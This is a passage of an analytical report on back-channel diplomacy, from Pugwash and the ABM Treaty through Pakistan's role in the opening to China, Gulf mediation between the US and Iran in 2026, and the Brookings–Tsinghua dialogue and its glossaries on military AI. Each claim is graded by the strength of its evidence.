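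Von Hippel recounts in *Arms Control Physics* that in 1964 American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that ABM systems would not work against a determined adversary. The Soviet side did not readily agree. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, that year, Mikhail Millionshchikov, an eminent Soviet physicist, argued in favour of Soviet defences. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still held that view in June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged him at Glassboro, New Jersey, to accept limits on missile defence. He replied that it was offensive weapons that needed limiting.

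Moscow then quickly changed its position, agreeing in the summer of 1968 to negotiate on defensive as well as offensive systems. The talks opened in November 1969. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. It prohibited nationwide missile defences and limited each country to two sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler gave the scientists much of the credit. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), he attributed the idea behind the treaty to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want governments to act on them. He argued that American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960 and that some of them took it into the Kennedy administration. It then spread to the Soviet Union through Pugwash, the Doty group and eventually the negotiations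 themselves. In Adler's view, the two governments could have different motives but needed a common idea of what an agreement could look like, which the experts supplied.

Matthew Evangelista focused on the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using interviews and Russian archives to argue that Soviet scientists came to accept the American case and then pressed it on their own government. His work helped make such networks a normal subject for Cold War historians. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, cite his remark that these networks were part of a "crowded stage".

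Cost or strategy could explain the Soviet change of mind without any scientists. Missile defence was expensive and worked badly, and the Soviet Union completed only about half of the launchers it had planned around Moscow. But cost alone doesn't explain why it agreed to negotiate, because it could have stopped building without a treaty. Strategy is the stronger rival explanation. In September 1967, between Kosygin's refusal and the Soviet agreement to negotiate, McNamara announced that the United States would build its own ABM system. Soviet leaders now faced a race against a richer country with better electronics, so a treaty that stopped both sides became attractive whatever they thought of the theory.

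The case of the physicist Andrei Sakharov complicates both accounts. In July 1967 he secretly urged the Soviet leadership in a letter to accept the American proposal that both countries give up missile defence. His letter shows that the scientists' argument was reaching senior officials before McNamara's announcement. But Sakharov was a weapons designer who did not attend Pugwash meetings, and he could have reached the same conclusion from his own calculations.

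The claim that unofficial talks changed the Soviet position therefore gets a C, though the evidence for it is stronger than for the claim about the test ban. Several participants on both sides have described the same process, and the Soviet arguments did change in the direction they describe. Minutes of the Soviet leadership's discussions in 1967 and 1968 could show whether anyone there used the scientists' reasoning. Most plausibly, Moscow had a strategic motive for a treaty, and the talks had already made the idea of limiting defences familiar.

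### American seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The problem of underground tests returned in the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He said he would resume at the end of the year unless the United States stopped too, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2019), the recollections of the physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in what followed. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the United States had to test its weapons for as long as it depended on them and that nobody could verify a ban adequately.

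Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and American scientists who favoured a test ban saw a chance to answer the second objection. In May 1986 Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who advised Gorbachev and was vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, hosted a workshop in Moscow on verifying a ban. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, attended. Later that month the NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement to put seismic stations, run by scientists from both countries, around each country's main test site.

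A team of American university seismologists moved quickly, and in July it set up the first instruments at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site. Two more stations followed. Being close mattered because the high-frequency waves that help distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake fade with distance. In 1962 Khrushchev had offered three sealed boxes of instruments with no foreigners living beside them, whereas the Soviet government was now letting Americans operate three stations in a region that had long been closed to them.

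Both governments limited the project. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and made the Americans switch off their instruments during its tests. The United States made it harder for Soviet scientists to visit the matching stations around the Nevada test site.

This case gets an A for the claim that a private group obtained Soviet consent to American monitoring on Soviet territory. The signed agreement, the stations and their recordings all exist, so the claim doesn't depend on tracing an idea through a chain of memos. It is also clearer than usual what would have happened without the private group. Gorbachev might have admitted official American monitors if Washington had wanted to send them, but the Reagan administration would not negotiate the test ban they would have verified. In 1986 Gorbachev therefore needed an American partner outside the government, and the NRDC was available.

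Claims about what the stations led to are harder to support. In a joint experiment in 1988, each government measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 the two agreed on verification rules for a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The scientists had shown that foreigners could work near a Soviet test site without disaster, which probably made these steps easier. But Soviet policy on inspection was loosening anyway. In September 1986 Moscow accepted on-site inspection of military exercises in Europe, and in 1987 it signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles with extensive inspections. The claim that the seismologists contributed to the later nuclear agreements rests mainly on participants' accounts and gets a C. *How They Ended an Arms Race*, in Peace Magazine, contains such accounts from Cochran, von Hippel and two other scientists of their work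 with Velikhov, though its title credits them with more than this evidence supports.

The project did not achieve its sponsors' main aim of ending American testing. The United States continued to test until September 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### The channel to Hanoi

The Vietnam case differs from the others because one party, North Vietnam, was a Soviet ally rather than a superpower, and because Pugwash contacts carried messages during a war. The State Department has published much of the American record in its series *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

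In June 1967 Kissinger, by then an occasional consultant to the US government, attended a Pugwash meeting in Paris. Herbert Marcovitch, a French microbiologist, offered to go to Hanoi with his friend Raymond Aubrac, a former leader of the French Resistance. Aubrac had a personal connection to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president, that no American diplomat could match, because Ho had stayed in his house in 1946.

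The two Frenchmen reached Hanoi in late July. Ho received Aubrac, and the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, discussed terms with both men. He insisted that the United States stop bombing North Vietnam before any negotiations, but indicated that it need not announce the halt publicly. This was useful because an unannounced halt would be less embarrassing for President Johnson. Marcovitch and Aubrac reported the conversations to Kissinger, who relayed their account to Washington.

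In August, Johnson's officials wrote a reply offering to stop the bombing on the understanding that productive talks would follow promptly. The United States would assume that North Vietnam would not take military advantage of the pause. Marcovitch and Aubrac were to take the reply back to Hanoi, but American aircraft struck the city heavily in the days before the planned trip, and the North Vietnamese refused the two men visas. They had to give the message to Hanoi's representative in Paris, Mai Van Bo, on 25 August.

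The administration had approved the targets earlier, bad weather had delayed some of the attacks, and the few officials who knew about the channel failed to hold the bombers back in time. The raids therefore did not begin as a deliberate signal. Washington then suspended bombing close to Hanoi while it waited for an answer, but continued it elsewhere. The North Vietnamese saw this as an offer with a threat attached. They rejected the message in September, and on 20 October Bo declined to see the intermediaries again.

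The documents prove that the channel carried messages in both directions, but it gets a D for any effect on the war. Johnson made the August offer public in a speech in San Antonio on 29 September, so its wording outlasted the channel, but that wording came from Washington and the intermediaries had only delivered it. Talks between the two governments opened in Paris in May 1968, after the Tet Offensive, a large communist attack on South Vietnam, and Johnson's decision to restrict the bombing. These events explain the talks much better than the previous summer's conversations do.

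Marcovitch and Aubrac had excellent access and reported what they heard, but they could not make either government want the terms on offer. North Vietnam was already preparing the offensive, and Johnson would not stop the bombing unconditionally. Coordinating the bombing of Hanoi better with the talks would certainly have given the channel a fairer trial, but it would not have removed these obstacles.

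### Access, and leaders who wanted the idea

In the two cases that earn an A for moving an idea into policy, the idea reached a leader who already had a use for it. Khrushchev wanted a test ban with few or no inspectors, and the black boxes offered a way to get one. Gorbachev wanted to show that his moratorium was serious. Evangelista attributes the speed of such changes to the concentration of power in the Soviet system. Outsiders found it very hard to reach the few people who made decisions, but a scientist who got through could see policy change within weeks. As the system opened up under Gorbachev, more people gained access, but opponents also became better able to obstruct his decisions.

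Scientists and private groups sometimes needed only one receptive leader. Gorbachev could admit American seismologists to Kazakhstan on his own authority, but a test ban also needed Reagan's consent, which an agreement with the NRDC could not provide. Khrushchev's acceptance of three stations in 1962 likewise did not commit the US government. Of the four cases, missile defence was the only one in which both governments eventually wanted limits, and it produced the most important treaty. It is also the case in which the scientists' contribution is hardest to separate from what the governments would have done anyway.

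The selection problem also applies here, since receptive leaders might have made the same decision without the scientists. The NRDC project is the best evidence against this objection, because Gorbachev could not have obtained American monitors from the American government. The black boxes are weaker evidence, because Soviet seismologists could have suggested automatic stations to Khrushchev without going to London.

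These channels also shared uncertainty about who was speaking for whom. Velikhov's visitors dealt with it by signing an agreement that named the two organisations and what each would do. Nobody did anything similar in 1962 for the number of inspections. On 28 December, almost four months after the London conference, Kennedy still had to explain to Khrushchev that the American scientists who signed the black-box statement were "speaking as individuals and none were seismologists".

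## When have third countries carried messages or hosted talks between rivals?

In 1962 neither Washington nor Moscow could be sure whom the Pugwash scientists spoke for. There is less doubt when a head of state carries the message, as Yahya Khan, the military ruler of Pakistan, did between President Nixon and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai. American files now show the route most of these messages took.

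### Pakistan between Washington and Beijing

When Nixon took office in January 1969, the United States did not recognise the People's Republic of China, and the two countries' diplomats met only occasionally, in Warsaw. Nixon was already determined to improve relations, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. That summer he visited Pakistan, an ally of the United States and a friend of China, and asked President Yahya Khan to tell the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that he wanted better relations. *Getting to Beijing* (Dube, 2011) recounts that a White House aide later told Pakistan's ambassador, Agha Hilaly, that there was no hurry and that Yahya should mention it at some natural moment.

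The Warsaw talks moved faster at first. *Who Invited Whom?* (Rodman, 1971), a chronology prepared for Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, shows that on 20 January 1970 the American ambassador suggested sending a representative to Beijing. A month later the Chinese agreed to receive one. The talks lapsed after American troops entered Cambodia that spring. Kissinger then tried Paris, where the American defence attaché, Vernon Walters, told Chinese contacts that he had a message but could not get it delivered. In a September memo, *Contact with the Chinese* (Kissinger, 1970), Kissinger answered Nixon's question about trying Paris again. On 25 October Nixon turned back to Yahya, who was visiting Washington, and the next day he made much the same offer to the Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu.

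These are the main messages that then passed through Pakistan. The dates come from Rodman, Burr's *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (2002), and the delivery notes in the Office of the Historian's *China, January–September 1971*.

| Sent | Message | Delivered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 1970 | Nixon will send a senior envoy to Beijing or another capital | Yahya's visit to Beijing, 11–15 November | About 3 weeks |
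| Mid-November 1970 | Zhou will welcome an envoy to discuss American withdrawal from Taiwan | 9 December | Over 3 weeks |
| 16 December 1970 | Washington proposes early talks to prepare a higher-level meeting in Beijing | 5 January 1971 | 20 days |
| 21 April 1971 | Zhou will publicly receive an envoy or Nixon himself | 27 April | 6 days |
| 10 May 1971 | Nixon accepts and proposes that Kissinger come first, in secret | 19 May | 9 days |
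| 20 May 1971 | Washington promises to make no agreement with Moscow directed against China | 22 May | 2 days |
| 29 May 1971 | Zhou welcomes both visits | 2 June | 4 days |

Zhou told Yahya that Nixon's offer was the first American message to come "from a Head thru a Head to a Head", and that China took it seriously because Pakistan was a great friend. But Yahya was not fully discreet. In December he told the American ambassador about the conversation, and the ambassador reported it in *Telegram From the Embassy in Pakistan to the Department of State* (Farland, 1970). The telegram went to the Secretary of State, William Rogers, as well as to Kissinger, who had wanted no discussion of the matter outside the White House, and one of Kissinger's aides noted that the secret was out.

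Zhou's reply through Romania arrived on 11 January 1971. It was nearly the same as the message Yahya had brought, and Kissinger told Nixon that this validated the earlier message, according to the documents in *China, January–September 1971*. Zhou also said that Nixon himself would be welcome in Beijing. This first Chinese mention of a presidential visit came through Romania rather than Pakistan.

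In February a Chinese deputy foreign minister asked Norway's ambassador to pass on some comments and hoped that Norway could continue as a channel. In his report to Nixon, Kissinger guessed that Beijing had chosen Norway for its reliability, and remarked that the Pakistanis "might not fit as well". On 27 April, the day Hilaly brought Zhou's invitation through Pakistan's channel, Washington was trying to do without Pakistan. Kissinger's deputy wrote to Walters that day about opening a direct line in Paris, and the note for the Chinese included a promise that Washington would not reveal this line "to any other foreign country".

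### Did Pakistan change the outcome, the timing or only the route?

The documents clearly show that Pakistan carried the messages, so that claim is rated A on the evidence scale. Little evidence suggests that Pakistan caused the opening to China. Nixon wanted one before he spoke to Yahya, and Burr, drawing on Chinese sources, finds that Beijing pursued it just as energetically. In 1969 Mao had asked four marshals to study world politics, and two of them, worried about war with the Soviet Union, proposed playing "the card of the United States". The idea of sending an envoy had come up in Warsaw, and the idea of a presidential visit had come through Romania.

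Pakistan may have brought the opening forward, but probably only by weeks. The Romanian reply had almost the same content as the Pakistani one and arrived 33 days later. The longest delay, from January to April, had nothing to do with the messenger. Zhou blamed it on "the situation of the time", and the Chinese had told Norway that the war in Indochina prevented them from resuming the Warsaw talks. But Romania belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, so Beijing might have been slower to trust it with detailed arrangements. The claim that Pakistan hastened the opening gets a D because nothing in the record shows that it did.

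Pakistan's influence on the form of the first meeting is easier to see. Zhou had offered to receive an envoy publicly, but Nixon wanted a secret visit first. In *Message from President Nixon to Zhou Enlai* (Nixon, 1971), he left the travel and communications to Yahya's "good offices". Kissinger went to Pakistan in July on an announced tour, and the plan was for him to say he was ill and retire to a hill station. A member of his party recalls in ChinaFile's *The First American Official to Visit China since 1949* that they attended a public banquet, packed, and left for the airport at about three in the morning. Kissinger was in Beijing on 9–11 July, and Nixon announced his own trip on 15 July. A country like Norway could have delivered a letter but not hidden an American official on China's border. This contribution also earns an A.

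### The cost in East Pakistan

On 25 March 1971 Yahya's army began a violent crackdown in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, after a party based there won the national election. Estimates of the dead range from hundreds of thousands to three million, and about ten million people fled to India. In a cable that the National Security Archive has published, American diplomats in Dhaka protested at their government's silence, writing that "unfortunately, the overworked term genocide is applicable".

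Nixon chose to preserve his relationship with Yahya while encouraging Yahya towards a political settlement. The National Security Archive's *The Tilt* shows that he wrote "Don't squeeze Yahya at this time" on an options paper dated 28 April. Zhou's invitation had reached the White House the previous evening. Oldenburg (2024) argues that an unfriendly gesture towards Pakistan would have endangered the secret negotiations just as they succeeded. *Superpower Relations, Backchannels, and the Subcontinent* draws on Kissinger's own account, in which preserving the channel was his top priority before his July trip. The claim that the channel restrained American criticism gets a B because it comes from the official who depended on the channel.

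The channel can explain only part of the policy. Nixon and Kissinger also said they did not want to encourage secession in an allied country, and their leniency outlasted their need for a messenger. A channel in Paris largely replaced Pakistan's after July, as the National Security Archive notes, but in August the two men were still discussing the consequences of treating Pakistan too harshly. By then China was watching how Washington treated Pakistan, a friend of both countries. Nobody knows whether American pressure would have stopped the killing. But Washington could have depended less on Yahya by sending messages through Norway after Beijing asked for that channel in February.

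### Oman as a secret host

In 2012, Iran was holding official talks on its nuclear programme with the United States and five other powers, but Washington and Tehran had no private channel of their own. Direct contact with Washington was close to taboo in Iranian politics, and President Obama expected objections from Congress, Israel and the Gulf monarchies if it became public. Oman was on good terms with both countries and had helped to free three American hikers whom Iran had detained in 2009.

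American officials first met Iranians secretly in Muscat, Oman, in July 2012, with little result. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a more senior team there in March 2013 and said Washington would explore whether Iran could keep a small enrichment programme under strict limits. After Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president in June, the two sides met frequently in several cities and worked out much of the text of the interim agreement that Iran and six powers reached in Geneva on 24 November 2013.

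Oman also carried messages before the first meeting, and these caused confusion. Ali Akbar Salehi, then Iran's foreign minister, later said that he had sent a list of demands through Omani contacts, including recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium, and had received an encouraging answer. The American accounts describe a later and much more conditional offer. As with the number of inspections in 1962, each side could come away from an indirect exchange with a different understanding of what the other had conceded.

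Burns and other American officials have confirmed that Oman brought the American and Iranian governments together, so that claim is graded B. Oman's effect on the agreement is harder to judge because the talks had made almost no progress before Rouhani's election. Oman probably saved time, since Rouhani's negotiators inherited a working channel and reached a deal less than four months after his inauguration, but Iran and the United States made the decision to reach one.

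### Algeria and the accords of 1981

Algeria was more involved in the substance of the negotiations between Iran and the United States. Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and a year later Iran still held 52 Americans. The Iranian parliament set four conditions for releasing them, which concerned American interference, frozen assets, legal claims and the late shah's wealth. Iran would not negotiate face to face, so Algerian diplomats travelled between the governments from November 1980. They questioned each side about its demands and explained to the Iranians which of Iran's demands an American president had no legal power to grant.

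The result took an unusual form. On 19 January 1981 Algeria issued two declarations in its own name, and the United States and Iran each accepted the commitments in them. Neither had to sign a treaty with the other. The declarations dealt with the lack of trust in steps:

1. Washington moved nearly $8 billion of Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England, under the control of Algeria's central bank.
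2. Iran let the hostages leave.
3. Algeria certified that they had left, which released the money, much of it to repay Iran's bank loans.
4. A tribunal in The Hague took over the remaining claims between the two countries.

Iran freed the hostages on 20 January 1981, minutes after Ronald Reagan became president. The published declarations justify a grade of A for Algeria's part in the form and mechanisms of the agreement. They don't show that Algeria devised the terms, most of which began as Iranian conditions and American replies. There are also strong alternative explanations for the release itself, since Iran needed its money after Iraq invaded in September 1980, and neither side knew what Reagan would offer.

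### Switzerland's standing service

A protecting power is a state that looks after another state's interests in a country where that state has no embassy. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations allows this if the host government consents. Switzerland has represented the United States in Iran since 1980. Swiss diplomats help American citizens there and deliver messages, so a channel already exists when a crisis begins. Iran's office in Washington was under Algeria's protection until 1992 and has been under Pakistan's since then.

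In January 2020, after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Washington used the Swiss embassy in Tehran to urge Iran not to escalate. Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, injuring many but killing none, and indicated through the Swiss that its retaliation was over. Officials confirmed the exchange, so the claim that the Swiss carried these messages gets a B. Any claim that the messages prevented a war gets a D, because Iran had its own reasons to limit its response and had warned Iraq before firing.

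Even a protecting power, with its official standing, cannot always tell who is behind a message it delivers. In May 2003 the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, sent Washington a page of proposals for a broad settlement that he believed Iran's top leaders supported. American officials doubted this, suspected that he had helped shape the text, and did not reply. That episode also gets a D.

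### A scientific meeting ground in Austria

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) let scientists from East and West work in one place instead of meeting only at occasional conferences. President Johnson proposed such a centre in 1966. Scientific organisations from twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded it in October 1972. Neutral Austria restored a palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna, and rented it to the institute for a token sum. Because the members were academies and similar bodies rather than governments, East Germans could join even though the United States did not yet recognise East Germany. An American, Howard Raiffa, was the first director, and a Soviet official, Jermen Gvishiani, chaired the council.

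The staff avoided weapons and worked on other cross-border problems, such as energy, water and air pollution. Their best-documented success was RAINS, a computer model that calculated where each country's sulphur emissions would fall as acid rain and what it would cost to reduce the damage. European negotiators used its results to set national limits in a 1994 sulphur treaty. The claim that RAINS influenced the treaty gets an A, but the treaty came after the Cold War and the negotiation was mainly European. The claim that the institute improved relations between the superpowers gets a C, since it rests largely on the memories of people who worked there.

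The institute was neutral and Austria provided its building, but neither protected it from disputes between its members. The Reagan administration ended American government support in the early 1980s, amid concern about Soviet spying, and a private academy took over the American membership.

### Messengers in the US–Iran war of 2026

Third countries have carried messages throughout the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. *US sends 15-point ceasefire proposal to Iran via Pakistan* (Poland, 2026) reported on 25 March that Washington had sent its terms through Pakistan. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, acknowledged the role the next day, according to *Pakistan confirms mediating US-Iran talks as 15-point proposal under review* (Arab News, 2026). Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, also confirmed it at a cabinet meeting, according to Arab News'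 *Pakistan says US-Iran ‘indirect talks’ taking place through Islamabad*. The delivery gets a B because both the sender and the messenger are on record. Dar's government called its work mediation, but Pakistan was a go-between state and had not written the terms.

A ceasefire followed in April. In June Pakistan's interior minister took a letter to Tehran, and on 11 June, as American aircraft attacked again, a Pakistani spokesman asked journalists not to "draw curtains" on the mediation, according to Space War's *Pakistan says engaged in US-Iran mediation despite escalation, urges talks*. Within days Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced a deal and an "immediate and permanent" end to military operations, according to Arab News' *Why is Pakistan involved in a US-Iran peace deal?* (2026). The two sides reached a memorandum of understanding that month. But by 1 December negotiations had been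 deadlocked for months and the American navy was blockading Iranian ports, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026).

By then Qatar was proposing terms as well as carrying them. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), citing American media, describes a draft interim agreement that Qatar had discussed with Iran and then given to both sides. Under the draft, Washington would lift the blockade and unfreeze some assets, and Iran would admit international inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the Strait of Hormuz under an arrangement with Oman that Washington opposed, and talks on the nuclear programme would follow. Iran was studying the draft, and the White House had not commented.

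Having more than one messenger had become a problem. Qatar usually dealt with Iran's foreign minister, the speaker of parliament and the head of the national security council, while the United Arab Emirates had developed a channel to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. On 3 December Vice President JD Vance met officials from both Gulf states, reportedly to make sure they gave Tehran a consistent message. Two channels helped Kissinger in 1971 because the same Chinese reply came through both, but two channels help much less if each messenger explains the American position differently to a different part of the Iranian government.

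A US envoy has credited Qatar and Pakistan with aiding the diplomacy (Hilotin, 2026, *US envoy pushes for 'timeout', credits Qatar, Pakistan*). That supports a B for the claim that they kept negotiations going. The larger claim that the intermediaries produced the ceasefire or the memorandum gets a C because the evidence is still mostly their own statements.

### Why small states seldom propose terms, and what they gain

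Great powers are reluctant to let a mediator shape the terms, and a small state has little to offer or threaten that would persuade them. A small state that makes a proposal also risks its access, since the side that dislikes the terms may stop using it as a channel. Even when Pakistan appeared to speak for itself in 1971, Washington had supplied the words. *Recent Messages Between US and PRC*, an American list of the exchanges, shows that Yahya was to tell Zhou on about 1 May, as his "personal views", that Nixon wanted to handle the negotiations himself. This gave Nixon some deniability without giving Pakistan a say in the terms.

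Algeria and Qatar could go further because Iran was refusing direct negotiations in 1980 and talks had stalled in 2026. The parties to these disputes also had things they could exchange in stages, such as prisoners, money, inspections and passage for ships. Only one party to each dispute was a great power. Two great powers that have made contact can negotiate without an intermediary, as the United States and China did when they moved their contacts to Paris. By late November 1971 they were discussing the India–Pakistan crisis directly, according to the Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*.

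Go-betweens accept this limited role because it benefits them in other ways. For the Gulf states in 2026, the main benefit is safety. Xinhua notes that they were among the first to suffer from the war and fear attacks if it resumes. Oman has similar reasons to keep the peace across the Strait of Hormuz. Switzerland and Austria gain prestige and regular access to powerful governments. The Jerusalem Post's *Swiss talks put Qatar, Pakistan at the center of US-Iran de-escalation* describes Pakistan's "renewed relevance in Washington". A government that gains standing by mediating has a reason to announce progress early, so Sharif's declaration of a permanent peace in June was weak evidence that one existed.

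The gratitude that intermediaries earn can be short-lived. Soon after Algeria secured the hostages' release, the Reagan administration approved a sale of tanks to Morocco, Algeria's rival. In *Filling in Yahya on Your China Trip* (Kissinger, 1971), a message of 29 October, Kissinger thanked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, for his "instrumental" help with China. Seven weeks later, Pakistan lost its eastern half in a war with India, and Yahya resigned.

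## Which unofficial US-China channels deal with AI, and how do they work?

The Americans and Chinese who meet unofficially to discuss AI usually have no message to deliver, unlike Yahya Khan, who carried messages that Nixon and Zhou had approved. Most are scholars, former officials or retired officers, and they spend much of their time finding out what the other side means by terms such as "autonomous weapon". The table lists the main policy dialogues. Scientists and AI companies also hold their own meetings.

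| Dialogue | Organisers | Known meetings | Place of AI | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security | Brookings; Tsinghua University | First round October 2019; 14th in February 2026 | The whole subject | Two parallel glossaries; essays |
| Military AI | Probably INHR; earlier the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Since 2018; Thailand in May 2024 | The whole subject | Draft code of conduct; 22 testing practices |
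| Digital economy | National Committee on US-China Relations; China-US Green Fund | Eighth round October 2025 | One of several topics | Consensus text |
| Nuclear fail-safe | Nuclear Threat Initiative; Asia-Pacific Leadership Network; Grandview Institution | October 2024 and October 2025 | A possible danger to nuclear systems | Meeting summaries |
| Track 1.5 | Asia Society; International Department of the Chinese Communist Party | Since 2023; third meeting August 2026 | One item on a broad agenda | Chinese official summary |

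Other channels are less well documented. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs runs an AI dialogue with Americans. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, attended its third meeting, according to Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025). Grandview, a Beijing think tank, runs talks on strategic stability with the British mediation group Inter Mediate. Those talks cover the effect of AI on nuclear security, according to CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supports them.

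### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

After a July 2019 session on AI at Tsinghua University's World Peace Forum in Beijing, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), described the request in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion between members of the two teams. The first round took place in October 2019. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest funded the dialogue, and the teams met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

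The organisers want participants who know about AI or military affairs and who will keep coming back. Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, leads the American team. The Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, who meet among themselves between rounds and do not all attend every round. More than 30 people from the two countries met in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025), and over 40 met in Munich three months later (CISS, 2026). Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue when he worked at Brookings, largely credits its survival to dinners and private conversations in the first months, which let the teams get to know each other before the pandemic forced them online.

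Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos on agreed topics. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American planners believe their Chinese counterparts don't know how easily an image-recognition system can mistake a bus for a missile launcher, they will expect China to deploy such systems quickly and without proper tests. They will then be tempted to skip their own tests to keep up. A Chinese memo describing the same weakness gives the Americans one less reason to hurry.

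Meserole says the memos helped his team rebut people who wanted to rush military AI into service (grade C). His argument has a gap, because the officers who buy a system may not understand its weaknesses even if a professor in Beijing does.

The teams also work through scenarios, many of them written by Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. She starts with an accident, such as an AI-enabled weapon doing something its owner did not intend, and does not say which country owns it. Players then discuss how to stop the accident from becoming a war. When the teams meet in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes play on the same side. The two teams take turns supplying the scenarios, and Schneider found their choices informative because each team proposed the dangers that worried it most.

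For several years the teams published nothing about the dialogue, which made it easier to speak freely. By the spring of 2024 Brookings was ready to list some points of agreement. The teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with the laws of war, including the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. They also agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

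Their disagreements did not always follow national lines. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar in Shanghai, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human abilities in every area. Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believed it was coming. An American who had met only Lu might have reported to Washington that China did not expect such systems soon.

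When the teams do publish, they often write separately and release the results together. Members of both delegations contributed to one collection on military AI, including Sisson, who wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Writing separately spares them from negotiating every sentence, but readers have to work out for themselves how far the two sides agree.

The teams' contact with officials is the least visible part of the cycle. Brookings wrote that the teams had kept quiet partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly, but it did not describe any briefings. In a rare public account of such contact, CISS (2026) reported that the Chinese team met Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, in Geneva in June 2026. It said he briefed them on China's positions and encouraged them to continue their academic work.

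### The glossary of AI terms

Dong Ting, a researcher at CISS, joined the dialogue's terminology group in September 2023. Dong recalled that everyone at the time agreed governments should manage the risks of AI, but the discussions kept returning to what those risks were. The two teams could have signed a sentence such as "autonomous weapons must remain under meaningful human control" and still have disagreed about which weapons it covered and what it required.

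The Brookings and Tsinghua teams each compiled a glossary of AI terms, taking definitions from their own government's publications where possible, and then compared the results. China Daily quoted Dong as saying that the exercise was "about understanding why we define things differently". This method was quicker than writing a joint glossary. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had taken ten years to produce the joint glossary of nuclear terms they published in 2022, though Xiao said that their example encouraged the teams. The teams discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024 and released their two glossaries that August.

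The entries on autonomous weapons in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) show that the two sides can use the same term to mean different things. The American experts used a Pentagon definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator is watching and could stop.

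The Chinese experts relied on a paper that China had submitted to United Nations talks in 2022. That paper separates acceptable autonomous weapons, which governments should regulate, from unacceptable ones, which they should prohibit. In CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), an unacceptable weapon has these features:

- It can kill.
- No human intervenes or controls it at any point in its mission.
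- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what humans predicted.

The American definition of an autonomous weapon includes a drone that circles above a battlefield and attacks any radar it detects, even if its operator can call it back. China would not class the same drone as an unacceptable autonomous weapon, because the operator can stop it. The Chinese wording suggests that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. If so, a ban on unacceptable weapons would affect very few that any army would want to buy. An American negotiator who heard that China favoured a ban on autonomous weapons could easily expect much more than China was offering.

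The Chinese experts said that scholars had developed the term "meaningful human control" and that it was not an official military term. They took it to mean that a human confirms the weapon's actions at critical points, including just before a strike. The American experts used a definition from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It requires operators to make informed decisions, to know enough about the target and the weapon to judge whether an attack is lawful, and to be properly trained. The weapon must also be designed and tested for effective human control.

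An officer who approves every strike after a two-second glance at a screen might satisfy the Chinese definition but would fail the American one. A well-informed officer who launches a thoroughly tested missile, which then picks its own target from a group of enemy ships, might satisfy the American definition but not the Chinese one, because nobody confirmed the target. (The Pentagon's own directive avoids the phrase and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".)

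The teams have since added terms for broader risks. At the February 2025 round, they proposed 20 terms and each team defined nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Some of the American definitions could themselves cause confusion. In the American glossary, a risk is existential if the event would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of humanity, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Most researchers who study existential risk use the term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, which is a far higher threshold.

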